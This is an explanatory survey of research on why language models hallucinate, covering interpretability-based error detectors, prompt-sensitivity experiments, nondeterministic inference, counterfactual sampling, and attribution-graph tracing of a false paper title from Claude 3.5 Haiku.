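Detectors based on sparse autoencoders use features that researchers can try to interpret, whereas probes on raw activations do not show which concepts their predictions rely on.

In *From Noise to Narrative* (2025), Suresh, Joseph and colleagues had Gemma 2B summarise 1,006 articles. A separate model scored each summary from 0 for faithful to 1 for hallucinated. The researchers predicted 27% of the variance in these scores from the features active while Gemma read each article, before it wrote anything. They also correctly predicted, 73% of the time, whether a summary would score above or below the median. The hallucinations were again contradictions of a supplied text rather than false claims about the world.

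Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, looked for features that favour a wrong answer. For each feature, they calculated how much it directly adds to the logit of the wrong token minus how much it adds to the logit of the correct one:

$$C_i=s_i\,d_i\cdot(u_{\text{wrong}}-u_{\text{correct}}).$$

Here $s_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, $d_i$ is its direction in the residual stream, and each $u$ is the direction that raises the logit of the corresponding token. They kept the 100 features with the largest average effects in the later-middle layers of Gemma 2 9B and trained a probe on them. One of these features was most active when the model replaced the correct year with 1993.

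The detector's AUC was 0.93 on 360 test examples similar to its training data and 0.80 on trivia questions from a different dataset. Its published accuracy and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 15% of correct answers in the first test and 23% in the second.

Chen and colleagues describe their method as causal. The formula traces a direct path from a feature to the answer's logit, which an ordinary probe does not. But it leaves out the feature's indirect effects through later layers, which could strengthen or cancel the direct one. Calculating a feature's contribution also doesn't test how the answer would change if the feature were removed.

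### When a correct prediction explains the error

A probe can predict that an answer will be false without explaining why. Suppose a probe reads the activations after the prompt "Opera: Fidelio. Composer:" and gives a 90% chance that the answer will be false. The model then wrongly answers "Mozart". If the probe is well calibrated, nine in ten answers with this score are false, so the error "was to be expected", as Hempel required of an explanation. Meeting that requirement is not enough, because a falling barometer also makes a storm highly probable but does not explain it.

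The probe's score of 90% shows that the activations after the form resemble those that came before false answers in its training data. These activations may be part of the process that produces "Mozart", or they may reflect the model's uncertainty about opera, which could be a side effect of whatever causes the error. Or the probe may have learned to recognise forms, as some detectors may have learned to recognise JSON. The score would be the same in each case, and it would not explain why the model chose Mozart over Weber.

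Running the probe on the plain question as well would narrow this down. If the score there is also 90%, the probe is responding to something the two prompts share, and its success with the form doesn't explain why only the form failed. If the score is 10%, the probe has found a difference between the two runs at a known layer and token. An investigator could start there, but the difference could still be a side effect of the failure rather than its cause.

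A predictive feature counts as a cause only if changing it changes the answer. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven small models answering trivia questions. They trained probes that predicted errors with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.73, then moved the activations along each probe's direction by six amounts just before the model began its answer. None of the false answers became correct. Roy and colleagues suggest that the directions may correlate with errors without causing them, or that a change at one layer and one token may be too crude to correct them.

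Directions that predict other behaviours do not always influence them either. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examined directions in three models that predict when a model will abandon its answer. Removing the two weaker predictors changed nothing, although at least one was a statistically significant predictor. Removing the strongest made the model abandon its answer 4.8 percentage points less often. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), adding small amounts of a direction that perfectly separated true from false had no consistent effect.

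If an intervention on a feature leaves the answer unchanged, the feature may still have played a role, because a backup may have produced the same answer, as with Billy's rock. An intervention that does change the answer needs a comparison, since almost any large disturbance can change what a model writes. When Suresh and colleagues switched off the ten most predictive features for the worst quarter of their summaries, the average hallucination score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. Summaries chosen for their high scores tend to score lower after any change, so this drop should be compared with the drop from switching off ten other features.

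Even with that comparison, an average over 252 summaries would support only a general claim about those features. To show that a feature caused the answer "Mozart", an experimenter would have to change that feature while the model processes the Fidelio form and see whether "Beethoven" becomes more probable than "Mozart".

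## Small changes in a prompt that turn a right answer into a wrong one

A small change to a prompt, such as changing one word, may leave the meaning of a question alone or reverse it. Anyone who describes two nearly identical prompts should therefore state what stays the same as well as what changes.

### Four kinds of comparison

The examples in this table are invented, apart from the car wash.

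| Comparison | Example | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different words or format | "Who composed the opera Fidelio?" and "Opera: Fidelio. Composer:" | The fact and the right answer | The wording or layout |
| Similar words, different meaning | Whether to walk or drive to a café 50 metres away, and to a car wash 50 metres away | Nearly all the words | One detail, and with it the right answer |
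| Added irrelevant text | The plain Fidelio question, alone and after "I saw The Magic Flute last week" | Every word of the question, and the right answer | The text around the question |
| Same prompt, run twice | The plain Fidelio question, asked on Monday and on Tuesday | The whole prompt | The random draw, or rounding inside the computer |

If a model gets a fact wrong only when the wording changes, it can evidently produce that fact. But a model that recommends walking to both the café and the car wash may never have been able to answer the car wash question, and may have got the café question right by repeating a familiar answer.

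Running one prompt twice measures how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. This does not give a pair of near-identical prompts, but the other three comparisons need it as a control.

### Why one prompt can get two answers

The most obvious reason is sampling. Suppose the format made no difference, so that the model answered "Beethoven" to the Fidelio form 69% of the time, as it does to the plain question in the invented figures. A tester who tried each prompt once would still see a right answer to the question and a wrong answer to the form 21% of the time (0.69 × 0.31).

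Models that run on shared servers can give different answers to the same prompt even with greedy decoding, which ought to remove this variation. This happens because computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on an OpenAI forum, gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, which a computer works out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1.

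In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the order varies mainly because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip's programs split up long sums, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because parallel processors finish at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab argued that this is not the main cause, since repeating one operation on the same data usually gives an identical result.

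Rounding changes the logits very little, so under greedy decoding it changes the next token only if the two highest logits are almost equal. The half-point gap between "Mozart" and "Beethoven" after the form is far too large for rounding to reverse. But a long answer contains hundreds of tokens, and if rounding changes the choice at a near-tie early on, the rest of the text can be different.

Engineers can remove the variation by making the order of additions independent of the batch. In one test, this raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They can instead stop batching requests, but *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, reports that this severely reduces the number of requests a server can handle.

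In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) ran 240 economics prompts five times each on 38 models at a temperature of zero. The final answer still changed between 0.6 and 0.7 times on average over the five runs. He sent his requests through a gateway that forwards them to companies hosting the models, so differences between hosts may account for some of the changes. Whatever the cause, an experimenter who uses a commercial service has to repeat each prompt even at a temperature of zero.

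### Repeats and variants on easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes as one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout.

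The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one success in four tries at a family was enough, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants.

Random errors alone would also cause a fall. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try will get four in a row right 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. So the result shows that the models are less reliable than their single-try scores suggest, but not that particular variants make them fail. Showing that would require finding that answers differ more between variants than between repeats of the same variant.

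The failure rates are also a poor guide to how models do on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so most failures were not errors of factual recall.

### The same question in other words

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on factual questions with sampling switched off. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in their original wording. A small language model, trained to write paraphrases that cause errors, then reworded these questions. DeepSeek-V3 checked whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and a wrong answer counted as a failure only if it did.

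The table covers three sets of questions. Each cell gives the share of originally correct answers that became wrong after a single paraphrase, followed by the share that became wrong after at least one of five paraphrases.

| Model | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35%, 71% | 37%, 81% | 55%, 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40%, 51% | 46%, 61% | 42%, 54% |
| GPT-5 | 10%, 26% | 8%, 18% | 6%, 15% |

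In one case, the right answer was "Greek", and two paraphrases of the question led to "English" and "film".

These figures are for deliberately awkward paraphrases, so everyday rewording probably causes fewer failures. The paraphraser's special training was not essential. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 7B failed 51% of the time with paraphrases from DeepSeek-V3, which did not have that training, and 46% of the time with those from the trained paraphraser. Both paraphrasers had the same instructions, which asked for confusing phrasing.

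Failures were concentrated on certain questions. If every paraphrase of a SimpleQuestions item had an independent 40% chance of making DeepSeek-V3 fail, the model would have failed at least once in five attempts on 92% of the items. It did so on only 51%. The model therefore answers some questions correctly under almost any rewording and fails on others under most rewordings.

If a model gets a question wrong under most rewordings, its original right answer may be the exception that needs explaining. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 25% of the SimpleQuestions items correctly before any rewording. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, which are fairly likely when a question asks for a language. A model can still make a lucky guess under greedy decoding, and it will then repeat that guess every time it is run with the same prompt.

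Yu and colleagues could not identify what makes a paraphrase harmful. Harmful and harmless paraphrases had very similar distributions of length and grammatical complexity. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on paraphrased questions with the right answers made the model more consistent but did not increase the number of facts it could produce. The share of SimpleQuestions items it answered correctly under every paraphrase rose from 6% to 17%, while the share it answered correctly under at least one paraphrase fell from 38% to 35%.

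### Confident errors about facts the model can state

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, used a stricter test of whether a model can state a fact. The model had to answer correctly six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They then asked the same question after a preamble about either a child who wants help with a school project or two students, Alice and Bob, who are taking a test. They counted a wrong answer under greedy decoding as an error about a known fact.

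Next, they measured how certain the model was of its wrong answers, using measures such as the probability of the first token. They set a threshold that separated right answers from wrong ones as well as possible. Between 10% and 40% of the errors had a certainty above that threshold. After the child's preamble, about 20% of the errors by the base model Mistral 7B had a probability of at least 0.5, and about 20% of those by the version trained to follow instructions had a probability of at least 0.9.

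When a model makes these errors, it is not guessing because it lacks a fact. Its confidence is high, so rewarding it for abstaining at low confidence would not prevent them.

The two preambles often caused errors on different facts. Of the known facts that a model got wrong after at least one preamble, it got only 30% to 50% wrong after both. The confident errors overlapped more than they would by chance. For the instruction-following Mistral on trivia questions, 36% of the facts with a confident error after either preamble had one after both, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size. This overlap makes it unlikely that they are just noise.

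However, the experiment changed the number of worked examples as well as the preamble. The prompts that tested knowledge included three, while those with a preamble included one. The story about Alice and Bob also describes Alice as the smarter student and has Bob answer the questions, so a wrong answer may be a fair portrayal of Bob. The child's preamble does not have this problem.

### One detail changed in a familiar question

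*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes a question about getting to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models advise the user to walk because the distance is short, although the user needs to bring the car. The paper attributes this error to training text that connects short distances with walking so often that the distance outweighs the purpose of the trip. On 500 everyday choices of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2.

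The paper also tests factual knowledge with 2,925 questions. Each describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules out one of them. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. Changing "did not formulate" to "formulated" would make Einstein the right answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, at low reasoning effort, chose the wrong scientist 699 times. In 61% of those cases, it correctly answered separate questions about the decisive fact for each scientist. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, it made only 5 errors. The model could usually state the relevant facts, and it could compare two scientists when the prompt supplied those facts, but it often failed to recall and compare in one answer. More reasoning reduced its errors to 182, but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's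 from 73 to 92.

The evidence for the paper's theory about frequent patterns is weaker. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what would happen if models simply preferred the better-known name. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort, the error rate was 17% in those cases and 34% in the others. The paper suggests that errors depend instead on how often the training text links a scientist to a particular award, institution or field, but the experimenters could not count such links because the models' training text is private. The same doubt applies to the idea that a model answers "Mozart" because his name is so common in text about opera.

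Newer models seem to fall for fewer traps. SimpleBench is a test of more than 200 questions, including trick questions. Its makers used to state that ordinary people outperformed every model, but they have crossed out that statement, which compared an average of 83.7% for nine people with 81.9% for Claude Fable.

### An irrelevant passage

Akimitsu's economics experiment used two versions of each of 60 graduate-level problems, one with an added passage that looked relevant but was not needed. The median length was 37 words for the passages and 226 for the problems. Every model answered both versions, which had the same right answer, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain the result.

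Average accuracy fell from 58.7% without the passage to 46.4% with it, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Models that reason by default before they answer lost 11.4 percentage points, and models without a reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not detectably reduce the drop caused by the passage.

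The wrong answers were hard to recognise. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the model's stated reasoning in 85% of responses with the passage and 86% without it. The models also rated the versions with the passage as slightly easier, though the difference was only marginally significant.

The 12-point loss is the right answers lost minus any wrong answers corrected, so it doesn't show which models changed their answers to which problems. To see whether one model changed its answer to one problem, an investigator would have to compare all five runs of both versions. With the passage, models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same answer across runs more often, while the answers of models that reason by default varied more.

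The experiment also doesn't show why the passage is harmful. The passage might suggest a wrong method, or any 37 extra words might have some effect. Testing a third version of each problem, with an equally long but plainly unrelated passage, could separate these explanations.

### Whether rigid grading creates the effect

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts may come from the grading. If a test accepts only "Beethoven" and a reworded prompt leads the model to write "the composer of the Ninth Symphony", a program that compares strings will record an error even though both answers refer to the same person.

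Simhi and colleagues first counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact expected text. They then removed apparent errors that contained a synonym of the right answer, differed from it by only a few letters or shared most of its word stems, along with some other doubtful cases. This eliminated between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors. They call these removal rules very harsh, so the removed cases probably include some real errors. Most models still had more than 1,000 errors about known facts.

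Yu and colleagues also used exact matching for PopQA, but a language model graded the other two sets. If exact matching were the main cause of the failures, PopQA should have by far the highest failure rates. It has the highest single-paraphrase rate for DeepSeek-V3, but not for Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-5. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the sets also contain different questions. Their examples of failures also include a change from "Spanish" to "unknown", which is a loss of accuracy but not a hallucination, because the model abstained.

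Errors in checking the paraphrases could have a similar effect. DeepSeek-V3 classified 87% of the first paraphrases for TruthfulQA as keeping the meaning, while human annotators accepted 83% in a sample of 100 questions. Some of the counted failures may therefore come from paraphrases that altered the question.

A grader that wrongly rejects 5% of right answers would make about 5% of stable answers appear to fail after rewording. Together with variation between runs, this could account for much of GPT-5's failure rate of 6% to 10%, but not for Llama 3.1 8B's rate of 35% to 55%.

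The objection is weaker for questions with fixed options. In the test with two scientists, only two responses across all the models named neither candidate, so nearly every error was a clear choice of the wrong person. Each of Akimitsu's problems has one verifiable answer, and a second language model's grades matched the first grader's on 97.6% of a sample of 2,750 responses. The two graders could share a bias, but it could produce a gap of 12 points only if it affected the versions with the irrelevant passage far more than the others.

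Rigid grading can therefore inflate published rates of prompt sensitivity, but it does not explain the whole effect. For a single pair of near-identical prompts, the investigator can tell whether grading caused the difference by reading both answers.

### What the model would have answered

To apply a but-for test to the format, an investigator has to determine what the model would have answered to the plain question. Under greedy decoding, with rounding under control, the investigator can find out by running that question. If the model sampled its answer, the test could be about either what the model would answer if asked now, with a new random draw, or what it would have answered on that occasion, with the same random draw.

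Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, give the second meaning a precise form. They follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes an intervention, which changes something and observes new outcomes, from a counterfactual, which asks how a past event would have gone. To define a counterfactual, they separate the model's fixed computation from its random draw. The method adds a random number $U_j$ to the logit $z_j$ of each token and picks the token with the highest total:

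$$\text{next token}=\arg\max_j\,(z_j+U_j).$$

If each $U_j$ is drawn independently from a standard Gumbel distribution, this procedure selects every token with exactly its softmax probability at temperature 1. Under that distribution, the probability of a value below $x$ is $e^{-e^{-x}}$. All the randomness is in the numbers $U_j$, which the investigator can hold fixed while changing the logits.

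Suppose the random numbers were 0.3 for Beethoven, 0.2 for Mozart and −0.5 for Weber. After the form, the totals are 5.3, 5.7 and 3.0, so the model answers "Mozart". After the question, the same random numbers give totals of 6.3, 5.2 and 3.0, so it answers "Beethoven", and the format has changed the answer. If the random numbers had instead been −0.4, 1.0 and −0.5, Mozart would have had the highest total after both prompts, and the format would not have changed the answer.

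Someone who sees only the answer "Mozart" does not know which random numbers produced it. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore randomly sample sets of numbers that would have produced the observed text, then run the changed model with each set. They study changes to the model rather than to the prompt, but the method works the same way for both because both alter the logits. In their experiments with GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, changes aimed at one concept, such as gender, also altered unrelated text.

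The result depends on how the computer makes its random draws. Instead of adding Gumbel noise, a program can give each token a section of the range from 0 to 1 as wide as its probability, then draw one number in that range to choose a token. Both methods produce the same probabilities for every prompt, but different counterfactuals. The table gives the probability of each answer to the plain question, using the invented logits and assuming that the model has answered the form with "Mozart".

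| What the investigator assumes | Beethoven | Mozart | Weber |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new random draw | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| The same Gumbel noise | 54% | 44% | 1% |
| The same single number, with sections in the order Beethoven, Mozart, Weber | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| The same single number, with sections in the order Beethoven, Weber, Mozart | 46% | 44% | 10% |

"Mozart" is more likely in the last three rows than in the first because the answer to the form is evidence that the draw favoured Mozart. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that data on a model's outputs cannot show which mechanism is right. They choose Gumbel noise because it is simple and matches a model of human choice that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927.

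An investigator who has the server's sampling program and a record of its random numbers can replay the draw with the other prompt and see whether the answer changes. Few users have such records. Without them, it is safer to claim only that the form made "Mozart" more probable, which anyone can check by sampling both prompts many times.

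## Tracing one false answer inside the model

Rewording a prompt can show what changes a model's answer, but not the steps that lead from the prompt to the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced some of these steps for a hallucination that no experimenter had induced. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they asked it to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a lesser-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined to name one.

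Their main tool was the attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They start by building a replacement model, in which more readable parts take the place of the original's MLP layers. These parts form a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the output of every MLP layer from a set of features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

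$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP layer's output. The matrices $W$ are learned weights. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. The transcoder is trained to make accurate estimates with few active features, because a short list of features is easier for people to read.

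The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7% (zero would be a perfect copy). Ameisen and colleagues also built a replacement for a smaller 18-layer model. The replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of prompts that the original completed correctly but without high confidence.

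To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model by copying the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and holding them fixed. They also add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce but do not explain it. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though possibly by different steps.

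With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is simple arithmetic. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and connects to a target feature $t$ with weight $w_{s\to t}$, its influence is the product of the two, and the target's total input is the sum of all such influences:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

A positive influence helps to activate the target and a negative one suppresses it.

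Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the influences, scale those entering each node so that they add up to 1, and put them in a matrix $M$. The sum $M+M^2+M^3+\dots=(I-M)^{-1}-I$ gives each node's total influence on every other node, over paths of all lengths. For example, if one feature supplies half the input to a second, which supplies 40% of the input to the answer's logit, that path has a strength of 0.2. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically leaves a tenth of them and lowers the share of behaviour the graph explains by 20%. The researchers label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group related ones by hand.

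The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers raise or suppress a group of features in the original model and check how the output changes. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph includes a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

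### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues first studied what determines whether the model answers a question. When they gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". The name was unfamiliar, but a sentence like this nearly always continues with a sport. When they asked about Batkin's sport in the chat format, the model apologised and said it could not find a record of him.

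The graph for the start of this apology contains two competing pathways. Features related to sport make naming a sport more likely, while "can't answer" features make the apology more likely. The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active on almost any prompt in chat format, so declining appears to be the model's default. They also receive input from "unknown name" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

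When asked the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features for Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. The table shows what happened when Lindsey and colleagues altered these groups of features.

| Person in the question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Raise "known answer" and "known entity" | The model names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
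| Michael Jordan | Suppress "known answer" | The model sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan | Raise "unknown name" | The model does not decline |

The result for Batkin shows that raising these features can turn an abstention into a hallucination. The sport seemed random, which suggests that the features have more influence on whether the model answers than on which sport it names. The replies about Jordan are harder to interpret because the prompt asked for a one-word answer, so "Underspecified" may be as close to declining as the model could get.

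The last row does not fit the simplest version of the theory, in which the "unknown name" features are enough to make the model decline. The "known answer" features may still have outweighed the "unknown name" features, or the graph may lack other important parts. Lindsey and colleagues also report having to change features by large amounts relative to their natural activations, and conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

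In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found related features in open models. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if every answer was wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they looked for features active on only one of these groups. The best ones separated known from unknown names in all four categories. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

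Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Raising the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every time, and removing that feature's direction from its weights greatly reduced how often it declined. Raising the "known" feature had only a slight effect. In contrast to the result in Claude 3.5 Haiku, raising the "unknown" feature also made Gemma decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

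These changes were also large, about twice the size of the residual stream in the relevant layers. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features affected refusals in the chat model. This suggests that post-training linked refusal to a signal that pretraining had already produced.

### The false answer about Andrej Karpathy

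When asked to name one paper by Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". It apologised when given the same request about Batson and said it could not confidently name a specific paper.

For Batson, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features were active, but the "known answer" features were not. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features, the others weakened and the model hallucinated. Strengthening them further increased the effect.

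Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues substantially suppressed the "known" features, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually declined to answer.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how weak recognition could be enough. Suppose a single "can't answer" feature becomes active when its total input exceeds 3.

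| Person in the question | Input from the chat format | Input from "unknown name" | Input from "known entity" and "known answer" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Batson | +6 | +3 | 0 | 9 (active) |
| Michael Jordan | +6 | 0 | −12 | −6 (inactive) |
| Andrej Karpathy | +6 | +1 | −5 | 2 (inactive) |

Karpathy's name produces less than half as much suppression as Jordan's, but the feature stays inactive. If the suppression were −3 instead of −5, the total would be 4 and the feature would be active. The real model has many such features, and their combined effect competes with the features that favour an answer.

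In Lipton's terms, the foil in this comparison is an abstention. The model gave no correct answer about either Karpathy or Batson, so the two requests are not a near-identical pair. The experiment therefore helps explain why the model named a paper instead of declining to answer, but not why it gave a false title instead of a true one.

The intervention is also not a clean but-for test. Lindsey and colleagues usually suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, but in normal operation a feature's activation never falls below zero. To test whether the model would have declined if it had not recognised the name, an experimenter would have to set the recognition features to exactly zero. The request about Batson provides some evidence that the model would have declined, but the two names may differ in other ways that affect the answer.

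Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, states the conclusion more firmly than the paper does. It says a "misfire" can occur when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The paper presents the mechanism as a hypothesis with some supporting evidence. The paper also attributes the choice of title to the model's knowledge that Karpathy works on deep learning, which assumes the model knew more than his name.

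### Why recognition was enough to suppress the default

An attribution graph shows only active features unless the researchers add others. This is a problem for explaining hallucinations, as Ameisen and colleagues discuss, because the important fact may be that a "can't answer" feature was inactive. The researchers found the relevant features by comparing known names with unknown ones and looking for features active for at least one of them. Without such a comparison, they would have had to search through tens of millions of inactive features.

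An August 2025 joint report by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers lists the general problem as unsolved. Attribution graphs explain why a model did one thing, but not why it didn't do another.

The published account establishes that recognition of Karpathy's name worked against the model's default of declining to answer, and that this recognition was weaker than for Jordan. Even if the graph contains the right features, these findings don't fully explain why recognition was still strong enough to overcome the default. For that, researchers would need to know the total input to each "can't answer" feature, its threshold, and the strength of the features that favoured an answer. They could also repeat the request with the names of other researchers, from obscure to famous, and find the point at which the model stops declining. If the same internal quantity predicted that point for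 most names, the mechanism would explain more than one case.

The account also assumes that the model could not name a real paper by Karpathy. Lindsey and colleagues do not report rephrasing the question, which can bring out facts that a model fails to state at first. If another wording had produced a real title, the error would have been a failure to retrieve a fact, and naming that paper would have been a better answer than declining.

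Factors unrelated to knowledge can also affect whether a model declines to answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly simplified the square root of 27 to 3√3, but replied that it didn't know when instructed to act as a preschool student. The graph for this second reply showed features for young children increasing the activity of "I don't know" features. A feature for hard problems also contributed. In the same role, the model answered a question about the square root of 25, but increasing the activity of the difficulty feature made it more likely to decline. Anthropic presents this as a preliminary result from a single graph.

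### Why the model chose this title

Lindsey and colleagues consider the title a reasonable guess, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is well known in that field. But many other papers would be reasonable guesses for the same reasons, and the researchers did not set out to explain why the model produced this one.

A model may give a false answer because that answer is more famous than the correct one. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that about 40% to 70% of false answers named something more popular than the correct answer. For instance, a model might name a better-known director than the one who made the film. About 20% to 40% of the false answers named something that appears with the subject of the question more often than the correct answer does.

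These figures do not show that fame causes errors. In 61% of the scientist questions in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at low reasoning effort, was half as likely to err on these questions as on the others, but because they were the majority, about 45% of its errors still named the more famous scientist. That share is within the range that *Popular but Wrong* reports.

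A link between the specific person and the answer may matter more. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city often mentioned alongside his name. They studied such errors in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B by blocking the flow of attention from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. If blocking it changed the output probabilities for a wrong answer more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error an associated hallucination. Of Llama's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated hallucinations and 7,381 were other errors.

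The associated hallucinations depended on the same processing stages as correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from how they defined the category, but altering the activations at the name and at the last token gave a similar result. Existing detectors separated Llama's associated hallucinations from its correct answers with AUCs of only about 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other errors. Training a model to refuse was also less effective for associated hallucinations, producing refusals for 33% of them and 82% of the others.

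Associated hallucinations were more common for popular subjects, making up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular group and 1% of those about the least popular. This fits the Karpathy case, in which the model recognised the name and gave a title from the right field. If that error was an associated hallucination, a signal that only tracks familiarity could not have prevented it. Cheang and colleagues did not test that prompt, so classifying the error this way is a guess.

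The exact point of the error is also uncertain. Karpathy co-wrote another paper whose title begins with the same word, "ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge". Since a model writes one token at a time, "ImageNet" could have been the start of a true answer, and the title became false only with the word "Classification". An attribution graph explains the choice of a single token, so to explain this title, researchers would need a graph for the token after "ImageNet" that compares the model's choice with the token that continues the real title.

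### The limits of the method

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successful cases, and say that even these show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A graph of an arbitrary false answer is therefore unlikely to be as clear as the ones for Jordan and Batkin. The one-quarter estimate also covers many other tasks, so it may not apply to hallucinations.

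Fixing the attention patterns leaves out part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the year in which World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. In the graph, the answer "B" led back to a feature for text that follows the letter B in a list. The graph did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention.

The same gap could matter for hallucinations. Ferrando and colleagues found that raising the "unknown" feature in Gemma made later parts of the model, including those that retrieve facts about the name, attend less to it. If recognition works similarly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, some of its effect on the Karpathy answer would be missing from the graph. A 2025 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread introduced a way to break down attention as well, which makes it possible to investigate this.

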